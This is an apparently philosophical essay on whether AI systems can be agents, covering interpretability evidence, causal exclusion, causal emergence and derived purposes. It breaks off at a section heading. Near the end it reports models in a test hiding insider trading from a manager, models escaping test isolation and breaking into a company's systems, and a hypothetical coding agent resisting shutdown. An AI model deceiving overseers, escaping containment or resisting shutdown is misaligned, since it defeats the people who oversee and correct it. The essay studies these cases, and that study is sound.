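Realists disagree about which mechanism an agent needs. One proposal is that an agent must have learned from the consequences of its actions. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning (copying correct answers) are not. Both learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough to satisfy the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. Butlin thinks these criteria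 are too lenient, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's *instrumental value*, its value as a means to something else.

Suppose a figure in a gridworld can step left to collect a coin worth 1, after which it is stuck, or step right, which earns nothing at first but leads to a square worth 10. A learner that judged each step only by its immediate reward would go left. A reinforcement learning system can learn to go right because that leads to the larger reward later. An image classifier never faces a choice like this in training, since calling one photograph a cat doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

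Pretraining a language model is more like training the image classifier, because a wrong guess about the next token doesn't change the rest of the text. Butlin's criterion therefore seems to exclude a model that has only been pretrained. The criterion is easier to satisfy if developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on multi-step tasks, such as repairing software, where an early command affects what the model can do later.

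Another proposal requires the system to evaluate possible actions using a model of its surroundings. Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems in general can have a minimal kind of agency, but that those that search ahead with a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability as essential to all agency, defining an agent as something that can model the outcomes of its possible actions.

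The gridworld policy may meet one proposal's requirement, that a system learn from consequences, without meeting the other's, that it have a model. It may have learned to go right because that led to reward in training, without containing anything that represents the reward or the route. Conversely, a chess program that searches through possible continuations has a model of what each move would lead to, even if programmers wrote all of it and it never learned anything.

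### Does success require a model?

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that any system that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a model of its environment. More exactly, they show how to recover the model from the system's policy by giving the system carefully chosen goals.

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. We can let the system choose between trying to have the door open more than k times in 100 pulls and trying to have it open at most k times, and require it to show which goal it is pursuing before it starts. A competent system will choose whichever is more likely. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards, its choices imply that the door opens about 70% of the time. Repeating this for other actions and situations gives an approximate model of the whole environment. The model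 is more accurate if the system can handle longer goals and fails less often. A system that only pursues immediate results doesn't need such a model.

This supports Dennett's expectation that flexible behaviour strongly constrains what is inside a system. But it doesn't refute Block, because the method uses only the system's choices. A gigantic table that listed the right choice for every goal would give the same answers about the lever, so we could extract the same model from it. The theorem shows that the policy must contain the information, but not that the system consults a separate model before it acts, which some realists require.

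### Reading a map from a network

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a *probe*, a small program that tries to read some fact from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new examples, that activity contains information about the fact, but the network may not be using that information to produce its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann raise this issue about beliefs in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested probes meant to detect whether a model believed a statement, and found that the probes could fail when "not" was simply added to a statement. They don't conclude that language models lack beliefs, since tracking what is true could well help a model predict text. In later work, they propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent and consistent across subjects, and that the model should use it to produce its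 output.

Arghal and colleagues, whose model was drawn to useless keys, also looked for a map inside the model. They recorded its activity before it reasoned about its next move, and trained a probe to tell from this activity whether each square was a wall, open, the goal or the model's own position. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at best. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on the same maps. The recovered maps nearly always included the goal's true position, but they often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too and showed walls poorly.

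The researchers then compared the model's moves with these maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the recovered map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the recovered one. This suggests that the model sometimes moved sensibly given a false belief about where things were, which is how someone taking the intentional stance would explain a mistake.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The model's moves matched the real map about 87% of the time, so the real map predicted them better than the map supposedly inside the model. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each blurry map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several possible positions, the recovered maps predicted the moves better than the real one. But allowing more positions gives a move more chances to count as correct. Some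 of the model's mistakes will also match the recovered map by luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so its later predictions couldn't depend on its earlier ones. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since someone who knows that paths often continue in the same direction would also beat it. But larger probes didn't consistently do better, which is some evidence that the probes were decoding a plan from the model rather than solving the maze themselves.

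Reasoning also lowered the accuracy of the recovered map from about 75% to 60%, but it made the next move easier for the probes to read. The researchers suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings to choosing an action.

### Changing what is inside

To show that a network uses information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, they copy part of the network's activity from one run into another. For example, they might copy the activity that represents the goal's position from a run where the goal is on the left into a run where it is on the right. If the model then goes left, that activity helps control the move.

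Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying activity from runs in which the goal or the model was elsewhere on the map. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map with probes had no useful effect. The model's choice of moves changed only when they altered every layer, either where the model processed the text of the map or just before it gave its answer. Altering every layer while the model processes the map is much like giving it a different map. The researchers acknowledge they haven't established that the representations they found cause the model's behaviour.

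Li and colleagues trained a small language model on moves from the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. This shows that the model uses information about its situation, but predicting legal moves doesn't require wanting to win.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela, without the program's usual search. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Intervening on the network's activity at squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on its choice of present move. So the network seems to look ahead even though nobody programmed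 it to.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, wrote rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line before it began writing that line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", though this no longer rhymed. The model was therefore using a representation of how the line would end to choose the words that came before it.

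This is good evidence that a system can represent an outcome and that the representation guides what it does, which is one of the realists' requirements. But the evidence concerns a single line of verse, and a plan to end a line with "rabbit" may disappear once the line is finished. To learn whether a coding agent has a lasting goal of passing its tests, researchers would need to find a representation of that outcome, change it, and see whether the agent's choices changed across many different tasks.

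## Whether agency can be real when lower levels show only mechanism

Even if researchers found a lasting representation of a goal inside a coding agent, someone could object that this representation is just more numbers, and that all the agent ever does is multiply them. As an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. Everything a language model does consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and a few other simple operations.
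2. Nothing about multiplying matrices involves a goal.
3. So a language model has no goals.

The same argument would also show that people have no goals, because everything a brain does consists of neurons sending signals to one another, and nothing about a neuron sending a signal involves a goal. An eliminativist might accept both conclusions. Anyone else has to reject the argument, which wrongly assumes that a whole can't have properties its parts lack. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this mistake the "Redescription Fallacy" and gives the example of someone who denies that a piano can produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

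A critic could repair the argument by showing that no arrangement of matrix multiplications can amount to pursuing a goal. That would require evidence about what such arrangements can do, and calling a system "only" matrix multiplications doesn't provide it.

### If the activations do all the work

In a more serious version of the objection, a system may have a goal, in some sense, but the goal doesn't cause anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2006) makes this argument in *Emergence*. He was writing about minds and brains, but the argument also applies to machines.

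Suppose a bishop attacks a chess program's queen, and the program moves the queen to safety. We might say that it did this because it aims to protect its queen. If the program is a neural network, its activations are the numbers it calculates on the way to choosing a move. The argument then runs:

1. The program's aim depends entirely on its activations. Two copies with the same activations could not have different aims. (Philosophers say that the aim *supervenes* on the activations.)
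2. The activations are sufficient for the move.
3. If something is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that supervenes on it can also cause that effect.
4. The aim is distinct from these particular activations, because other activations could have given the program the same aim.
5. So the aim does not cause the move.

Step 3 is the *exclusion principle*. It seems to have exceptions, as when two assassins fire at once and either shot would have killed the victim. But Kim finds it highly implausible that every action has two sufficient causes in this way.

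Kim's own view leaves a way out at step 4. Kim thinks that if we can define a mental state by its causes and effects, each occurrence of that state is identical to the physical state that plays this role, and has the same effects. A chess program's aim seems to qualify, since we could define it as whatever state results from threats to the queen and leads to moves that save it. On this occasion, the aim would then be those activations, and it would cause the move. It would have no causal power beyond theirs, but that is hardly a reason to deny that the program has aims.

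The argument may also prove too much. Block (2003) argues in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* that if low-level causes exclude higher-level ones, the only real causes are at the bottom level of physics. Physicists haven't ruled out that matter is infinitely divisible, in which case there would be no bottom level and perhaps no causes at all. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, until physicists settle this, nobody can know whether cancer ever causes death. Kim tried to avoid this consequence, partly by arguing that a mental state is not related to the state that realises it in the way a whole is related to its parts.

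If the exclusion principle rules out the aim as a cause, it also rules out the activations, because in a working computer the activations depend on electric charges in chips just as the aim depends on the activations. So the principle can't support the claim that a language model is *only* multiplying matrices, since it would deny the multiplication a causal role too.

### Causes that make a difference

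The philosophers List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the exclusion principle because being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that is sufficient for him not to get pregnant, but it isn't the reason he doesn't. They hold that a cause has to make a difference to its effect, which requires two things:

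- *Absent without it*: if the cause had been absent, the effect would have been absent.
- *Present with it*: in other similar circumstances where the cause is present, the effect is present too.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific to be the cause, since 200 mg would also have worked, and "a dose above 50 mg" is too general, since 100 mg would not have.

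The chess program's aim of protecting its queen passes both tests. Suppose the program moves its queen to the only safe square when it could have taken a pawn instead. If it had not aimed to protect its queen, perhaps because someone had trained it to value a queen no more than a pawn, it would have taken the pawn. If we keep the aim and change something irrelevant, such as the position of a distant pawn, the program still moves the queen.

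The program's decision to move the queen didn't depend on its exact pattern of activations. Suppose the pattern consists of ten thousand numbers, one of which is 0.4130. Whenever the program has exactly this pattern, it makes the same move, so the pattern is sufficient for the move. But if that one number had been 0.4131, the program would almost certainly have moved the queen anyway.

List and Menzies give an example from neuroscience, in which researchers recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of individual firings produce the same average, so List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the movement and the exact sequence did not. This reverses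 Kim's conclusion, since the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

This won't happen in every system. A pigeon trained to peck only at crimson objects pecks at an object because it is crimson, not because it is red. If a tiny change in one activation would have made the chess program leave its queen where it was, the aim would likewise fail the second test. List and Menzies also prove that a higher-level state and the lower-level state it depends on can both be causes, if the effect would disappear whenever the higher-level state came about in even a slightly different way. So we have to examine each system to find out which level its causes are on. This is easier with networks than with brains. Developers often round a network's weights to save memory, for example, which slightly changes its activations but usually leaves most of its behaviour intact.

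Kim would reply that a real cause must *produce* its effect, not just make a difference to it. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained clearly what production is. This complaint seems fair but not decisive, since some basic notions may have no further explanation. But if only the lowest level produces anything, then neurons don't produce behaviour either, and production gives us no reason to treat AI systems differently from people.

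The tests depend on which circumstances count as similar. List and Menzies accept this, and say that scientists who study higher-level causes normally expect them to work however the lower level realises them. A critic could also describe the cause as "having one of the many patterns that lead the program to save its queen", which describes the activations and passes both tests. But this description covers the same patterns that we group together when we talk about the aim, so it seems to restate the higher-level explanation rather than compete with it.

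### Evidence of agency, or its definition

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List applies these ideas to AI. An engineer can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, but nobody could develop software without also describing it as running programs. List argues that an AI system can likewise be correctly described as having beliefs and goals, even though it can also be described in terms of algorithms. If we need the beliefs and goals to explain what the system does, that is evidence that it really is an agent.

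List compares agency to gravity. Physicists have good reason to believe in gravity because it explains how things move. Similarly, for List, if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, that is evidence that the system is an agent, but it isn't what makes it one. Dennett, by contrast, defines an intentional system by how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

The two views differ on unusual cases. Block's gigantic lookup table behaves just like an agent, so by Dennett's definition it seems to be an intentional system. List could say that its behaviour is misleading evidence of agency. List could also accept that a system is an agent even when noise hides every trace of its goals, which would be difficult for Dennett to accept.

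This realism requires List to give some other account of what agency is. List defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent what things are like, and desires represent a state to bring about or rank such states. Under this definition, we can be wrong about whether a system is an agent, but we still need to know when an internal state represents a goal.

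The comparison with gravity is also weaker than it looks. List says that we may have good reason to treat an AI system as an agent if it is so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible". But those explanations might be infeasible only for us. Nozick's Martians would still need gravity to predict where an apple will land, whereas they could predict a stockbroker without mentioning beliefs. So our need to talk about a system's goals is some evidence that it has them, but it may also reflect the limits of what we can calculate.

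Low-level mechanism may also seem to leave no room for choice. A chess network that always plays its top-rated move will make the same move whenever it has the same activations. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we describe a coding agent only as wanting the tests to pass and having just seen an error. Some low-level states that fit this description lead it to reread the file, and others lead it to run the tests again. Both actions are possible given its beliefs and goals, even if only one is possible given its exact activations. So low-level determinism doesn't rule out alternatives at the higher level. But having alternatives isn't enough to show that the system is an agent, since a coin described only as "spinning in the air" can also land either way.

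### The running system and the chip

If an AI system is an agent, List argues, the agent is the system as a whole and not the device it runs on. We don't say that a person's brain, considered as a physical organ, chooses what to have for lunch. This makes sense for software, because one chip may run a chess program in the morning and a weather forecast in the afternoon, and an engineer can move a conversation with a chat model to another machine halfway through. (The chess player in the Game of Life isn't any particular cell either.)

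For a coding agent, the system as a whole presumably includes the network, the harness and any files that store its plans. An unused copy of the weights on a disk would not be an agent. Some systems act only when someone prompts them, and List compares these to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the time.

### Measuring cause at different levels

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to show mathematically that the causes in a system can be stronger at a higher level. He told Quanta Magazine that this is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real" (*A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, 2017).

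Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a measure called *effective information*. An experimenter sets a system to each of its n states equally often and sees what state comes next. The measure is the average number of bits that the chosen state tells us about the next one:

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that the system goes from state i to state j, and qⱼ is the overall probability that it ends up in state j.

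One of Hoel's examples works with any number of states. With four, we can picture a lamp with three "on" states and one "off" state. From any "on" state, it moves to each of the three "on" states with probability 1/3. If it is off, it stays off. When the experimenter sets all four states equally often, the lamp is equally likely to end up in each, so every q is 1/4. Setting an "on" state raises the probability of each "on" state from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Setting "off" raises the probability of "off" from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 bits. The average is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits.

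Grouping the three "on" states together leaves the lamp with two states, each of which always leads to itself, and effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a rise *causal emergence*. It occurs because the differences between the "on" states have no effect on what happens next, and the higher level leaves them out.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, criticised the theory. As Hoel (2021) explains in *A primer on causal emergence*, Aaronson objected that the comparison is unfair, because the experimenter treats the two levels differently. Setting four states equally often means turning the lamp on three times out of four, while setting two states equally often means turning it on half the time. The whole gain in this example comes from that change:

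| Description of the lamp | How often the experimenter sets each state | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4 each | 0.81 bits |
| Two states | "On" 3/4, "off" 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Two states | 1/2 each | 1 bit |
| Four states | Each "on" state 1/6, "off" 1/2 | 1 bit |

Hoel replies that using the same weights at both levels would mean counting the atoms in each position of a light switch before we could say how strongly the switch affects the bulb. This defence is reasonable for switches, since anyone testing one would try "up" and "down" equally often. It's harder to apply to goals. Suppose a program has several aims, and an experimenter sets each of them equally often. Counting "protect the queen" and "protect the rook" as separate aims gives them a larger share of the trials than counting them as a single aim to protect pieces, so the weights depend on how we group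 the states.

Hoel's theory selects the grouping with the most effective information, so the choice isn't left to taste. But there are 15 ways to group four states and 115,975 ways to group ten, so nobody could try every grouping of a large network's states. The selected grouping also depends on the measure, and Hoel admits that nobody has proved effective information is the only right one. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) found the effect with many other measures, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one formula. The one exception was overall effective information with states weighted by how often they normally occur, which is close to Aaronson's point.

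*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's account, objects that the account makes interventions ambiguous. Turning our lamp "on" could mean setting it to any of three states. This doesn't matter for the lamp because all three behave alike, but Hoel also allows groups of states that behave differently, and then the result depends on which state the experimenter happened to set. The paper adds that ignoring part of a system and then grouping its states can give a different result from grouping first.

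*Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) presents a newer theory that measures how much each level adds to a system's causal workings. This seems better suited to computers, whose circuits, machine code and operating system may all matter.

### Higher levels without agents

By Hoel's measure, the lamp's high-level description is better than its low-level one, but the lamp has no goals. Whirlpools and spreadsheets also have higher-level causes without being agents. So the argument from levels defeats the objection that an AI system can't be an agent because it only multiplies matrices, but it doesn't show that any particular system pursues goals at any level.

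Even the chess program is a doubtful case. In our example, a habit of moving the queen to a safe square whenever something attacks it would pass both of List and Menzies's tests, as the aim of saving the queen does. To separate the two, we could set up positions where the program can save its queen only by capturing the attacker or blocking its path. If the program does whichever works, only the aim predicts its moves.

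List thinks it is unnecessary to treat a chess computer as an agent that makes choices, because we can describe it as a device that follows a fixed rule from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. But List also notes a possible reply. If we can only state the rule by saying that the computer picks the move that scores highest on its objective function, we are still describing it as choosing. For a language-model agent, nobody has a short rule, either mechanical or based on an objective function. This makes the case for describing it in terms of goals stronger than for the chess computer, though researchers might still find that a collection of learned habits explains its behaviour better.

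## Whether an AI system's purposes are its own or its designers'

Even if a coding agent has a goal that guides what it does, someone could object that the goal belongs to the programmer who typed the task or the company that trained the model. On this view, the agent, like a hammer, has no goal of its own.

The objection relies on a distinction between two kinds of purpose. A *derived* purpose is one a thing has only because someone gave it that purpose or uses it that way. A blue line on a map stands for a river only because people draw it and read it as one. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) explains that the same is true of sentences, pictures and diagrams. A thermostat is for keeping a room at 20 degrees because someone installed it to do that. An *intrinsic* purpose is one a thing has in its own right. A bird's wing is for flying, though nobody designed it or uses it as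 a tool.

A wing is not an agent, so an intrinsic purpose can't be enough for agency. But it may still be necessary, and this is what the argument against AI agency claims:

1. An artefact has only the purposes that its makers or users give it.
2. An agent must have purposes of its own.
3. AI systems are artefacts.
4. So AI systems are not agents.

*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes the intuition that an AI system's purposes are its designers'. A rover driving across Mars seems to extend its engineers' agency rather than exercise its own, even if it sometimes surprises them.

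A purpose that someone else gave a person can also be that person's own. A child may take up chess because a parent wanted it, and twenty years later play only for their own sake. The argument depends on this being impossible, so its defenders need to explain why artefacts are different from people.

### What the sceptics require

John Searle holds that computers don't understand anything. According to *Intentionality* (1995), he thinks a computer could run a program good enough to pass for a person in conversation without any understanding, so its "beliefs" would at best derive from its users. His objection is to programs rather than to artefacts in general, and he accepted that a manufactured machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

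John Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. *Desire homuncularism* makes a similar point about the Go program AlphaGo, which doesn't seem to care whether it wins, and adds that a system indifferent to its goals should be easier to shut down. (Some philosophers think that only something that has to keep itself alive can care.)

Berkich discusses another version, from Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued in 1981 that an agent must be able to form intentions. She held that this takes a first-person perspective, which no rule-following machine can have. Berkich replies that a caveman who sees a tiger climbs a tree without first thinking "I shall climb this tree". Baker later accepted that dogs and infants have a simpler kind of agency, and that being made for a purpose doesn't make something inferior to a natural object.

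These philosophers argue that computers are not agents because they lack something, such as understanding or concern. Their arguments give little support to premise 1, which would rule out every artefact.

Fred Dretske comes closer to defending it, because he thinks a system's history matters. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), he requires that an internal state control behaviour *because of* what the state indicates, and that the system's own learning gave it this role. He compares three cases:

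- A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the boiler. The bend indicates the temperature, but it controls the boiler only because people wired it that way.
- The scarlet gilia, a wild flower, turns from red to white in summer, when the hummingbirds that pollinate it leave and moths take over. Something inside the plant tracks the season, but the plant has this mechanism because of what happened to its ancestors.
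- A bird eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids anything that looks like a monarch, including harmless butterflies. What it sees now controls what it does because of what that sight indicated in the bird's own past.

Dretske counts only the bird as an agent, but he doesn't rule out an artefact being one. *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (Dennett, 1995) quotes him as saying that we could in principle create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality (aboutness not derived from anyone else), but not one that had it from the moment of creation.

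### The vending machine and the survival robot

Dennett argues against the distinction between derived and intrinsic purposes. His example in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1987) is an American vending machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless metal discs put it into the same state, and we call that a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

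Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as a US quarter. The machine works exactly as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, holds that this change depends on whether the new owners selected the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If it arrived by accident, its acceptance of the first quarter-balboa means nothing.

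Believers in intrinsic purposes can accept Dennett's point about vending machines, so he turns to frogs. A frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving spots, which are usually flies, and triggers its tongue. Dennett supposes that zookeepers feed frogs by launching pellets past them. Over generations, frogs that are better at detecting pellets leave more offspring. Eventually the signal from the eye is about pellets, though there was no exact moment when it stopped being about flies.

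In his last example, you want to be alive in 2401, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to carry you around and protect you. You can't foresee what will happen, so the robot has to make its own plans, find energy, and bargain with other people's robots. It may spend a century on a project you would never have approved, or another robot may persuade it to give up its mission.

Sceptics would say that the robot still has only derived purposes, because you built it to serve you. Dennett replies that our bodies evolved as "survival machines" for our genes, a phrase he takes from Richard Dawkins, so by the same reasoning our purposes belong to our genes. He recommends that we continue to regard our purposes as real, and therefore accept that the robot's can be real too.

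An obvious reply is that neither genes nor natural selection wants anything, so our purposes can't derive from theirs in the way a robot's could derive from its owner's wishes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett was surprised that philosophers dismissed his claim about survival machines, since the biology behind it is uncontroversial. But a critic can accept the biology and still deny that our purposes are derived.

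Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects on more technical grounds that our purposes aren't derived in the way a computer's are. A computer has the function of doing a calculation if a programmer designed it to do so. A person's heart, by contrast, gets its function from what other hearts did in earlier generations, so we first need to know what makes them all hearts. We can't identify hearts by shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart, or by ancestry, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have a common ancestry but are different organs. If we identify them by their function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular. Nanay adds that the difference between our purposes and a computer's doesn't show that computers can't think.

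These objections make it doubtful that human purposes are derived, but they do less to show that the robot's are. Levy (2003) argues in *How to Psychoanalyze a Robot* that the possibility of Dennett's robot doesn't undermine original intentionality, and it's true that humans might have it whether or not robots do. But if the robot is now working against its owner, it is hard to see how it is still pursuing the owner's purpose. The sceptic needs to find some difference between the robot and us besides the fact that someone built it.

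### Does training give a network purposes?

On Millikan's theory, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that caused more things of that kind to exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is their function. A similar account might apply to neural networks, because training keeps whatever reduced the error.

Suppose a network is learning to tell zebras from horses. At first it gives "zebra" a probability p of 0.5 for every photograph. One unit inside it is active, with a value of 1, only when there are stripes. Another is active for a random half of the photographs. After each photograph, the training program changes the weight that connects each unit to the answer "zebra" as follows:

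change = 0.2 × (target − p) × activity

The target is 1 for a zebra and 0 for a horse. On the first zebra, the stripe unit's weight increases by 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.1. Horses don't activate the unit, so they don't change its weight. The random unit's weight goes up for some photographs and down for about as many others, so on average it doesn't increase. The stripe unit therefore comes to control the answer because of what it indicates, without any developer choosing it for that role.

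This looks a lot like what happened to Dretske's bird, which fits Butlin's view that such systems meet Dretske's criteria. But it isn't clear whether training counts as selection, learning or design.

Training differs from natural selection because there is usually only one network, and the program calculates how to change it instead of relying on random mutations. That may make training a better source of functions. Nanay's problem about hearts doesn't arise, because the unit that reduced the error earlier in training is the same unit that affects the answer now. Training also explains why a network's weights have the values they do, whereas Elliott Sober argues, in an argument Nanay discusses, that selection can't explain why the survivors have their traits because it only eliminates individuals.

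Training resembles learning in that the network changes in response to its own errors. However, developers then copy the trained network onto thousands of machines. On a strict reading of Dretske, the original might have purposes of its own and the copies none, since the copies have learned nothing themselves. Philosophers already argue about a similar case, that of Swampman, a creature who comes into existence by chance and is physically identical to a person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests that our intuitions about Swampman partly reflect how improbable he is. A copied network isn't improbable, since a company creates one every time it adds a server.

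Millikan's theory deals with copies more easily than Dretske's does. If developers copy a network because of what it does, the copies inherit its functions. Dennett replies to Dretske that a history of learning is only a symptom of what matters, the ability to respond flexibly to whatever happens next.

Training is also partly design, since developers choose the data and what counts as an error. A dog trainer likewise chooses what to reward, but the dog is the one that wants the biscuit. The comparison is imperfect because dogs like biscuits before anyone trains them, while an untrained network doesn't like anything. It seems fair to say that developers design the process, but the process, not the developers, determines what each part of the network does.

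The zebra network's stripe unit has a function, as a wing does. But a system can have many parts with functions without pursuing anything, so none of this makes the network an agent.

### When the learned goal is the wrong one

The clearest evidence against premise 1 comes from systems that learned something their developers didn't want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play a simple video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end.

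The network still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on its way to the right, in levels it had never seen. That makes its behaviour harder for a sceptic to dismiss as a malfunction, like a vending machine accepting a metal disc. If the network was pursuing a goal, it was one that nobody had asked for.

It is harder to say what the training had *selected for*, because running to the end and reaching the coin earned the same reward in every training level. Jerry Fodor similarly objected that we can't determine from natural selection whether a frog's eye detects flies or just small dark things. Dennett accepts that there may be no fact of the matter, as with the rival accounts of Ella's beliefs. However, developers can change the training so that the two goals no longer always coincide, as the zookeepers did for flies and pellets. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share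 of the training levels, the network made the mistake less often.

The network's history may therefore not determine whether its function was to reach the coin or the end of the level. But we can find out which one it heads for now by moving the coin.

### Where a purpose came from and what it does now

Critics of AI agency still often appeal to where a system's goals came from. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that AI systems have no agency because people set their "intentions" from outside, and because manufacturers modify any system that fails to serve its purpose, as they would a tool. Rehak attributes unexpected behaviour to randomness or error, and says these systems have no internal representation of their situation. But the network that kept running to the right was not behaving randomly, and the experiments on Othello and rhyming couplets are good evidence that some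 networks do represent their situation.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) defines agency more precisely, as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. Shkolnikov tested two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the role of Alpha, a trading system that has made money from an inside tip. Alpha's manager asks whether it had non-public information. In some versions, Shkolnikov told the model in the prompt that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns.

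| Effect of stating the objective on the preference for hiding the tip | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| When hiding it protected the gains | +12 points | +9 points |
| When hiding it lost the gains | +3 points | +4 points |

If the models had been pursuing returns, the sentence stating that objective should have made them *less* inclined to hide the tip when hiding it lost money. So the sentence changed their behaviour without giving them the objective it described. This evidence is only exploratory, because the models often failed checks on whether they understood which answer would lose money.

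Shkolnikov also discusses a 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The task prompt had supplied the goal, and the surrounding software kept calling the models until the task ended. Shkolnikov therefore considers the incident strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of a malicious objective of their own. This seems right, though the prompt didn't tell the models to attack Hugging Face. Like the survival robot, they pursued a goal they had been given, using means that the people who set the goal hadn't chosen.

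Shkolnikov argues that if training, the prompt and the surrounding software fully explain a model's behaviour, the behaviour can't show that the model has a further objective of its own. But genes, upbringing and circumstances may fully explain what a person does, and we don't usually infer that the person's goals belong to someone else. Shkolnikov also counts bacteria and Venus flytraps as having objectives of their own, which they got from natural selection. We would need a reason why natural selection can give a system its own objective but training can't. Shkolnikov suggests that learning through interaction with the physical world may be what is missing, but admits that this might not be enough.

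Shkolnikov's other standard is that a system have an objective that persists when the prompt and test conditions change. This standard is more useful, since researchers can test for it, and a model could meet it even if its objective came entirely from training.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one:

| Purpose | Where did it come from? | Who can change it? | Does it control behaviour now? |
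|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat's, to keep the room at 20 degrees | Its maker and the householder | Anyone who can reach the dial | Yes, if the heater works normally |
| The game network's, to run right | Training, though nobody intended it | Developers, by retraining it | Yes |
| Alpha's, to maximise returns | A sentence in the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | Apparently not |
| The survival robot's later projects | Its owner's design, then experience and other robots | The robot, and robots that persuade it | Yes |
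| A person's, to eat | Natural selection | The person, to some extent, and some drugs | Usually |

A purpose can be one's own even if it is easy to change. A drug can take away someone's appetite, but the hunger is theirs until they take it. How easily a purpose can be changed does matter for safety, however. A company that can rewrite its model's goals overnight has less to fear from them than the owner of the survival robot, who is asleep until 2401 and can't change the robot's goals before then.

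Knowing where a system's purpose came from may help us decide whom to blame when something goes wrong, but it does little to help us predict what the system will do next. If a coding agent resists being shut down because it is trying to finish its task, the programmer still has to deal with that resistance, even though the task was the programmer's idea.

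## Biological criteria of minimal agency applied to AI

Training can give a network a purpose that nobody intended, but some philosophers and biologists think an agent also needs something at stake. On their view, the simplest agents are single cells, which fall apart unless they keep working to maintain themselves. A trained network stays as it is whether or not it does anything, so they doubt that it can be an agent.

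In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) compare definitions from robotics, AI and biology and find that they share the idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they derive three conditions and hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

### The three conditions

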